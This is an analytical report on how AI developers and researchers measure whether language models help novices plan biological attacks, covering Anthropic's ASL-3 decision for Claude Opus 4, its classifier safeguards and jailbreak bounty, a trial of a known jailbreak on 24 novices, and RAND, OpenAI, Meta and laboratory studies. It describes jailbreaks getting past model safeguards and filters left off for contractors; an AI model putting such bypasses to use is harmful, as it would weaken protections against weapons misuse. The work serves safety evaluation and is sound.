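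These three tests are not independent, because Deloitte graded the plans, questioned the models and helped develop the virology tasks. If its specialists misjudged which steps are hard, the same mistake could have affected all three results. Anthropic also had evidence from several outside testing partners, who told it that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested Opus 4 before its release, but the system card does not give their findings.

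Even without the trial, Anthropic would probably have struggled to rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, given the specialists' report and the virology scores. The trial mattered more for the decision on Sonnet 4, because the virology results alone were not enough to rule out ASL-3 for that model.

### The case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2

Both of Sonnet 4's scores on the virology tasks were in the middle range, which calls for additional evaluation under Anthropic's rule. Anthropic correctly noted that they were below the rule-in line, but that alone does not qualify the model for ASL-2. The RSP requires a model to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold, and a score can be below the rule-in line without meeting that requirement.

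Anthropic also described Sonnet 4's distance from the thresholds of concern differently in the two reports it published with the models. It wrote in the system card that Sonnet 4 "remained below" the thresholds, and in the report on activating ASL-3 that Sonnet 4 "did not approach" them. Only the second description clearly satisfies the policy.

The specialists found that Sonnet 4 had improved too little to increase harm. In the acquisition trial, people using Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and all of their plans contained critical failures. Overall, Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had already judged safe under ASL-2, to need stronger protections.

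That argument has a weakness that Anthropic points out when discussing another test. Comparing each model with the one before can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which small gains add up until models pass a threshold without anyone noticing. A small gain over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not alarming, but that model's virology score had been inconclusive.

Stein-Perlman's complaint that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning on Sonnet 4 is fair. The decision was defensible, but readers had to work out the case for it from separate results, one of which required more testing under Anthropic's own rule.

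### What "precautionary" and "provisional" meant

Anthropic called the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". It had not found that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but applied the protections as a precaution while testing continued. It kept the option of returning to ASL-2, writing in its announcement that it might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

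Anthropic chose to start the work early, but once the tests had failed to rule out the danger, the RSP required it to apply ASL-3. The word "precautionary" can therefore make the step sound more voluntary than it was.

Ho and Berg largely agreed with the step, and the likely consequences of being wrong also support it. Unnecessary protections would have used some extra computing power and blocked some harmless questions until Anthropic removed them. But if Anthropic had released Opus 4 without protections it needed, the company could not have taken back any help the model had already given.

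### What the protections added

Under ASL-2, the main obstacle to misuse was the model's training to refuse. ASL-3 added classifiers, which are separate language models that read each request and answer as they appear and can stop the exchange. To train them, Anthropic wrote rules dividing requests into prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and clearly permissible, then generated artificial examples of each kind. Anthropic at first aimed the classifiers only at biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

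Slower and more powerful classifiers check conversations afterward. Anthropic also pays rewards for reports of jailbreaks, hires companies to watch for them on public forums and black markets, and retrains the filters when someone finds a new jailbreak. Legitimate researchers whose work the filters would block can apply for exemptions. Perrigo reported in May 2025 that the rewards program had uncovered one universal jailbreak, which defeats all of a model's safeguards at once. Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid the finder $25,000.

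The security half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights with more than 100 controls. One requires two people to authorize access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are large, this limit makes stealing them slow, which leaves time to notice. For illustration, copying a terabyte of weights at one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days. Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to attack by states.

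Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives evidence that the filters work. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. But the challenge concerned chemical weapons. The filters Anthropic later deployed were also smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to defeat.

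Anthropic also ran the new filters on material from one of its own uplift trials, in which people planned an attack. The filters caught every exchange, blocking either the request or the answer. They caught 72.3 percent of the virology questions, and Anthropic expected this lower rate because that test leaves out clearly hazardous information. The perfect score on the trial material is encouraging, but if the participants used a model without safeguards, as in the acquisition trials, they had no reason to disguise their requests, whereas a real attacker would have one.

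Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, with no numerical target, and did not promise that the filters would always hold. It expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considered this acceptable partly because jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse, and partly because it believed a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months.

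The acquisition trial casts some doubt on that last belief. Its participants had the model for no more than two days, and those with Opus 4 still scored far higher than the control group. An attacker who worked for two months could expect six days of access even if a jailbreak were available only one day in ten. Anthropic acknowledges in general terms that novices might be able to build a useful plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model. It judged this less likely than a need for continuing advice, though it said it could not be confident, and it provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. The critical failures in the plans support its judgment to some extent, since they suggest that two days of help were not enough.

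### Testing a known jailbreak on 24 novices

An appendix to the same report describes a related trial that Anthropic used to test the protections. Anthropic wanted to know how much help a novice could still get from a safeguarded model after someone had found a way around the safeguards.

The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. (This is more than either system card reveals about the novices in the acquisition trials.) They had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Anthropic divided them equally into three groups:

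- Eight people had only internet search tools.
- Eight had a model without safeguards.
- Eight had a safeguarded model, along with a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert tester.

Biosecurity specialists graded the plans on a rubric prepared beforehand. The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both the group with the jailbroken model and the group with only the internet. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between those last two groups. If the jailbreak had restored most of the model's usefulness, the two groups with a model should have done about equally well. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak seriously weakened the model's answers.

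Technical problems at the start kept the third group from using the models and the tool properly, so Anthropic gave the group three days instead of two. If the extra day more than made up for the lost time, the group's poor results are stronger evidence that the jailbreak was of little use. If it did not, the technical problems may explain part of the result. The tool did not fail outright, since Anthropic confirmed that participants could get virology answers through it and helped anyone who reported errors.

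The jailbreak could also have raised scores even though the trial found "no significant difference." If individual scores varied by 13 points, as they may have in the Claude 4 trial, a comparison between groups of eight would reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points, so it could miss a 10-point increase. The significant gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded groups is better evidence, because it shows that people lost much of the model's help even with a working jailbreak.

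Anthropic called the results preliminary and warned against assuming that they apply to all jailbreaks. This limit matters because the trial tested only one jailbreak, and an attacker would look for the best available. In other testing, Anthropic found that most jailbreaks degraded the model's answers, but by varying amounts.

The trial may not be separate evidence that an unsafeguarded model helps novices write better plans, because Anthropic does not name the model or say whether any of the participants also took part in the Claude 4 acquisition trial.

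### How Anthropic treated the threshold later

Anthropic has never announced whether Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and it did not return the model to ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Sonnet 4 was its most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, so Opus 4 and every stronger model had protections beyond ASL-2.

Anthropic explained the difficulty when it replaced the RSP the same month. It wrote that it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". By then its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial had not resolved the matter, partly because stronger models came out before such studies were finished.

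Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. That it could not rule out having crossed one was enough to justify protecting its own model, but it was a weak argument for asking everyone else to do the same.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy still commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The lower threshold, which Anthropic now calls CB-1, closely resembles CBRN-3 but covers only known types of chemical and biological weapons, not radiological or nuclear ones. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new kinds of weapons.

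Anthropic has since revised the higher threshold. It wrote that the version of the policy in force from 26 May 2026 changed the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". The blogger thezvi observed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that the new wording had narrowed the test to whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, leaving out other ways it might help.

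Anthropic now assumes that a capable new model passes the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In its Transparency Hub summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, Anthropic (2026) writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" this threshold. "Any model" includes Opus 4, so the question from May 2025 was still open sixteen months later. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having the capability because it is broadly stronger than earlier models already treated that way. Anthropic's estimate of the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons has also risen slightly, from "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 to "low but not negligible" in its summaries of models released from June onward.

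Anthropic did not apply the protections everywhere. The August 2026 report disclosed that from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the new filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* judged this the most serious matter in the report. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and the lapse does not show that anyone misused the models. But it was a very large exemption from the filters, and Anthropic had argued in 2025 that its safeguards were sufficient partly because it would vet anyone it exempted.

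By October 2026, Anthropic was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as meeting the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic gave it the same kind of filters it used on its larger models and, as with Opus 5, ran only automated tests of its abilities in biology.

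## Earlier studies that scored written attack plans

Before Anthropic's 2025 trials, RAND, OpenAI and Meta had each compared attack plans, or answers about parts of an attack, written with and without a language model. None reported a statistically significant benefit from using the model. Their results are now dated because they tested models from 2023 and 2024, but Anthropic has presented its own trials as an update to RAND's.

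### RAND's planning teams

In the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played non-state attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One team could use only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models, labeled A and B in the report. The main comparison was between the four teams without a model and the eight with one. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a complete operational plan.

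Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans separately, met to discuss disagreements, and then submitted final scores. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. This penalizes a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other. One team with model A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was √(1.25 × 4.50), or 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

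Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64 percent of the time. No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND called satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues estimated that their study could detect a difference of about one point and would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. An independent calculation from their published team scores gives a 95 percent interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of a model. The upper end is a tenth of the scale's eight-point range. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by 38 points out of 100. The two scales measure different things, but RAND would probably have noticed an improvement close to that size, even with twelve teams.

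The models had their ordinary safeguards. Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams turned to the internet instead. Model B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers and working around its refusals. RAND had given the teams a short guide to prompting and jailbreaking.

Three extra teams, all with access to a language model, showed how much a team's members could affect its score. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all fifteen. The third team knew language models well but lacked biological and operational experience. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest, but was scored without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credited the team's success to careful reading of the scientific literature,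 not to the model. Since no team of novices worked without a model, the study could not measure how much a model helps a novice.

### OpenAI's five tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people who worked alone. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of the biologists and half of the students access to GPT-4 as well as the internet, which made four groups of 25.

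Participants answered five separate questions, one for each stage from choosing an approach to releasing a weapon, instead of writing a whole plan. Each question concerned a different biological agent so that the answers could not be combined into a usable plan. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and most people finished in about three.

A specialist scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4, and a second specialist confirmed the scores. Accuracy meant including the key steps, and completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it, which makes the scale stricter than a count of correct steps.

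| Average gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, a researcher who tests many differences will find some that look significant by chance. Five measures, five tasks and two levels of expertise gave 50 possible comparisons, and correcting for all 50 would lower the usual 5 percent threshold to 0.1 percent for each. OpenAI notes that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant. Its summary, "at most a mild uplift", therefore describes the result better than "no effect".

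OpenAI also warned that conventional significance tests guard mainly against false alarms, even though missing a real danger may be the worse error in tests for catastrophic risk.

The experts gained more than the students, but OpenAI had also given them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent considerable time trying to get past its refusals, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of removing the safeguards. OpenAI listed the research version among the possible reasons its conclusion differed from RAND's, along with its larger sample, different scoring, shorter tasks and use of individuals instead of teams.

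### Meta's teams of two

Meta reported a similar study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used the internet, and the remaining teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

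Specialists scored four stages of each plan, from acquisition to delivery, for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success. Meta combined these into one score and found no significant uplift overall, for either model size or for either kind of weapon. Meta says it calculated the required sample size in advance, but it does not publish the number of teams, their scores or the size of effect the study could detect. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the models made almost no difference or a moderate difference that the study was too small to confirm.

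### How the designs differ

The table compares the three studies with Anthropic's second round of trials.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Anthropic, Claude 4 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two unnamed models from 2023 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B and 405B | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Safeguards | On | Off for experts, on for students | Unstated | Off |
| Who worked | Teams of three, most with some biology | Individual experts and students | Teams of two, low or moderate skill | Novices, apparently individually |
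| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to 5 hours | 6 hours | Up to two days |
| Task | Whole attack plan | Five separate questions | Whole attack plan | Acquisition plan |
| Help with using the model | Short written guide | Training session | Unstated | None |
| Score | Feasibility, 1 to 9 | Accuracy and other measures, 1 to 10 | Combined score for four stages | Percentage on a rubric |
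| Size of groups | 8 teams with a model, 4 without | 25 people in each | Unpublished | 8 to 10 people in each |
| Significance test | Yes | Yes, with correction | Yes | None reported |
| Result | 0.22 points lower with a model | Up to 0.88 points higher | No significant uplift | 2.53× and 1.70× |

The studies differ in too many ways for the numbers in the last row to form a trend. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of studies. RAND's and OpenAI's scales also start at 1 instead of zero, so dividing one average by another would not give an uplift multiple comparable with Anthropic's.

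### Did Anthropic's results update RAND's?

In a footnote to its September 2025 post on biological risk, Anthropic wrote that its results "provide an important update to previous research", meaning the RAND study, which it described as similar in design. It noted that models had improved substantially since 2023 and concluded that they were "now showing clearer warning signs" of contributing to biological risk.

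RAND's specialists found no satisfactory plan, and Deloitte's likewise found none without a critical failure. Anthropic's evidence of change is that plans written with Claude scored higher and had fewer critical failures than the control group's.

Part of that difference could come from the scoring. Suppose a plan needs ten essential steps, and a control participant gets three right while a participant with a model gets seven right. A rubric that gives equal credit for each step scores the plans at 30 and 70 percent, an uplift multiple of 2.3. A judge scoring feasibility might give both plans a 1 or a 2, because neither would work. RAND's scale allowed for partly sound plans, but its lower scores were for plans with catastrophic or major flaws, so it would probably have shown a smaller benefit than Anthropic's rubric for the same two plans.

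Safeguards are another plausible explanation for RAND's result. In Anthropic's jailbreak trial with 24 novices, the group with a safeguarded model, whose conditions were closer to those of RAND's teams, also showed no clear benefit over the internet alone. A trial of Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards on might also have found no clear benefit.

The participants' experience and the time they had may also matter. Most of RAND's teams included someone who knew biology, and they had weeks to search the literature. A novice with two days has more to gain from a model that answers questions quickly. However, the experts in OpenAI's study gained more than the students, so inexperienced users do not always benefit most.

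The best evidence that better models explain some of the change is the rise from 1.53× to 2.53× between Anthropic's two rounds, which were scored on the same rubric. The Opus 4 group had an extra research tool, but this comparison is still much closer than the one with RAND, although it covers only models from 2025.

Anthropic's claim is therefore reasonable as a warning that RAND's finding should not reassure anyone about newer models. Mouton and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own result. But the comparison does not show that RAND would have found uplift if it had repeated its experiment with Claude Opus 4.

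### Written plans in newer outside studies

If better models were the whole explanation, other groups testing recent models should also find large gains. Their results so far are mixed.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe the largest of these studies. Researchers at Amazon and the consulting firm Nemesys Insights had 527 people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a pre-release frontier model. The 139 people given the biological scenario had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a biology degree. They worked in three groups:

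- A control group of 45 wrote plans in one day with an ordinary search engine.
- A group of 49 wrote plans in one day with the model.
- A third group of 45 wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second.

The study could therefore distinguish help with writing a plan from help with improving one. At least two technical and two operational specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The organizers removed phrases that would have given this away, such as "the LLM told me". Anthropic does not mention this kind of check when describing its grading.

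The researchers counted uplift as material only if the difference was statistically significant after correction, was at least 10 percent of the scale, and appeared in both comparisons. They reported material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological weapons, which showed the least uplift of the four weapon types. The second comparison favored the model, because people revising their plans had four extra hours as well as the model's help.

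Sample size can't explain the contrast with Anthropic. The first comparison was between 49 people with the model and 90 without it, because it included the third group's first-day plans. A comparison of that size will usually detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, or a somewhat larger one after the correction. The difference Anthropic found for Opus 4 was two to three standard deviations, depending on what its "±" figures mean. Gupta and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect that large on their own scales.

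They may have tested a less helpful model, though, and they do not say whether it had safeguards during the exercise. Their participants also had only a day to plan an entire attack on a small fixed budget. The result shows that studies of recent models do not always find a large uplift in written biological plans, but it does not refute Anthropic's result.

By contrast, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for one difficult virology task with AI as with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, a news report on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, adds that the institute tested this capability in a real laboratory. AISI's ratio compares people's chances of writing a feasible protocol, so it is closer to a measure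 of success than Anthropic's ratio of rubric scores, but it covers only one stage of the process.

In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a much smaller trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a known virus. Ten could use only Reflection's Beam, and ten could use only a competing model, Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

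The average for Kimi K3 was more than 16 times the average for Beam, but that ratio depends almost entirely on one participant. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this because it had no internet-only group, though most of these novices made no measurable progress. Both models were far newer than Claude Opus 4, yet their users scored lower than the novices who used Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial, who averaged 63 percent. Less educated participants, a shorter deadline, a stricter rubric and refusals by the models could all have contributed to the gap, so scores from different trials reveal little about which of two models is more dangerous.

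### What would separate the explanations

The cheapest test would reuse existing plans. Deloitte could score RAND's plans on its rubric, and RAND's specialists could score Anthropic's plans for feasibility, with neither group knowing who had used a model. If Claude's advantage largely disappeared on RAND's scale, the rubric would explain much of the difference between the studies. If it remained, the next explanations to examine would be the models, their safeguards and the people using them.

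To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run a new trial, randomly assigning similar participants to the internet alone, a 2023 model or a newer model, with each model tested both with and without safeguards. All participants would have the same task, deadline and graders. A large gap between the old and new models without safeguards would support Anthropic's explanation. Including both novices and trained biologists would show whether the benefit depends on what users already know.

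Such a trial should also include models from several companies. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that outsiders rarely learn how one developer's model performs on another's tests. As an example, they said nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would do in Anthropic's acquisition trial. If several recent models produced similar gains under the same conditions, the evidence that models have improved since RAND's study would no longer depend on one company's participants and one unpublished rubric.

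## Whether a better written plan means success in the laboratory

All of these studies scored what people wrote. A higher score is a sign of danger only if people who write better plans are also more likely to succeed in carrying them out. Anthropic calls written trials "imperfect proxies" for real-world scenarios and does not claim to know how closely the two are connected.

The chance of success can be split into two parts:

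chance of success = chance of writing a workable plan × chance of carrying it out

Suppose 2 percent of novices using only the internet write a workable plan, and 10 percent of those could carry it out. The overall chance of success is 0.2 percent. If a model raises the first figure to 5 percent without changing the second, the overall chance is 0.5 percent, or 2.5 times as high. If the model also doubles the second figure by answering questions during the work, the overall chance is 1 percent, or five times as high. If nobody could carry out the plan, the chance is zero with or without the model.

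The second figure depends on things a written plan doesn't test. The person needs hand skills, materials and equipment, and must work out why a step failed, persist through months of failures, and avoid detection. The writer of a plan can describe how they would get equipment without having to get it.

The UK's AI Security Institute has come closest to directly checking whether scores for written protocols are right. It grades laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means that an essential component is missing, and it then had some of them tried in a real laboratory. This is good evidence that a rubric can identify feasible instructions. But the institute does not say how many protocols it tried, how often a high-scoring one failed, or who did the work. A novice might still fail with instructions that work for a trained scientist.

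The institute's report also gives a more modest result for novices than the "almost five times as likely" in news coverage. Novices with AI had 4.7 times the *odds* of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent succeeded with AI, making success 2.7 times as likely.

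### Two small pilots

In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone in both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people had suggested.

The pilot had little chance of detecting uplift. If the groups had four people each, the difference would have been statistically significant by the usual standard only if everyone with Claude succeeded and everyone without it failed. That was impossible because the internet-only group did well. The tentative evidence about tacit knowledge is also limited to basic protocols.

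*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would favor the AI group by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

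The researchers' observations are more useful than the count. An earlier version of the chatbot, which could see and talk, kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The text-based o1 did better, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A grader assessing a written plan would not see either problem.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The pandemic-prevention group Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded it. Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Forum.

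The participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

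The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research. The organizers gave participants the goal of each task but no protocol, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

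The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models in Anthropic's second round of planning trials. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available before the study ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, but some may still have had their refusal training.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did. In the table, a ratio above 1 favors AI. The intervals for growing cells were calculated independently from the published rates.

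| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.60 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.60 |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, statistical model | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

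The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. This benefit was statistically significant only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. That comparison is a little weaker than the main one, because the people who kept attending were not a random sample of those assigned to each group. Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI and reach significance more easily than the usual two-sided tests.

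The last two rows come from a statistical model that combines evidence from all five tasks. Hong and colleagues chose this model after seeing that few people had finished. It suggests a modest benefit, with a probability of about 86 percent that AI helps at all on a typical task. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to one typical task and could be higher for a long project, because small gains at each task can multiply.

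People with AI also got further before failing. A larger share of the AI group completed each of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, except the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the low rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from about 7 to 12 percent. They would have missed even a tripling, to about 17 percent, roughly one time in four.

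They can be more confident that success with AI was rare. Four successes in 77 would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 13 percent. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results, and the median prediction for the AI group was 27 percent. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. The trial therefore rules out the large effect that many informed people expected, but not a moderate one.

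### Where the novices went wrong

A later look at the trial's records suggests that many of the novices whom AI failed to help in the laboratory had bad instructions. People who hear about the result tend to assume that the instructions were good and the novices lacked the manual skill to follow them.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by SecureBio and RAND in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right components from a supplied set, and a suitable method for joining them, before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. According to the original records, 56 of them requested the right components. Only 12 people finished the task, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the manual work.

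But many people had requested several components, including wrong ones. When the analysts checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, they found that 27 had used the wrong components and another four the wrong method. Only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

Of the 48 people who started this task and failed, 31 had made a mistake that a specialist could have found on paper. If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Still, it suggests that better advice could have roughly doubled success on this task, and that more than half of the novices would still have failed.

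This matters for planning trials because it links a written decision to a physical result. Nobody with an unworkable approach could succeed. A workable approach didn't guarantee success, but the link still supports scoring plans by whether they would work more than it supports scoring them by how many steps are right.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial might therefore show more uplift, even if novices' manual skills have not changed.

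The participants also had trouble using the information the models could provide. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

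Heavier users of AI did no better than lighter users at growing cells. But UK AISI reports that in its own unpublished laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows what effect the model had, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder, and struggling participants may also ask more.

### Novices working at a computer

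If laboratory work is the main obstacle, novices should gain more from AI on biology problems they can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of such problems. Ten had no scientific or technical background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did coding and design tasks, each working either only with AI or only without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems and could consult several models, including some from the same mid-2025 generation as Claude 4.

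AI raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for novices without it and 22 percent for experts who had less time and no AI.

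Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 percent, while people with access to AI scored 25 percent. Novices therefore missed some of what the models could provide even before reaching a laboratory, because they asked the wrong questions or did not trust correct answers.

The exception matters because it was the task closest to writing a plan. On a long virology design problem, people with AI scored 53 percent and people without it scored 58, a difference that chance could easily explain. The organizers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which an attacker would have to find, and finding it may be where AI helps most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. The result is weak evidence against uplift in planning, but supplying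 that one document might have removed much of the models' advantage.

### Tacit knowledge and access to a laboratory

Skeptics doubt that better information makes novices dangerous, mainly because novices would still need tacit knowledge, especially the physical kind that people acquire only by practicing, and a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg report that virologists describe such laboratories as "expensive to assemble and operate, and difficult to acquire without being noticed". If either obstacle stops nearly everyone, a better plan does little to increase the danger.

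Ho and Berg think the first argument may be overstated. They note that expert virologists don't rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that some tacit knowledge isn't physical. Much of it is judgment that people could write down but usually don't, and a model may be able to supply it.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, makes a stronger case, arguing that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole protocol in weeks to months. By the same estimate, adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years. The paper also notes that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical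 sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living systems.

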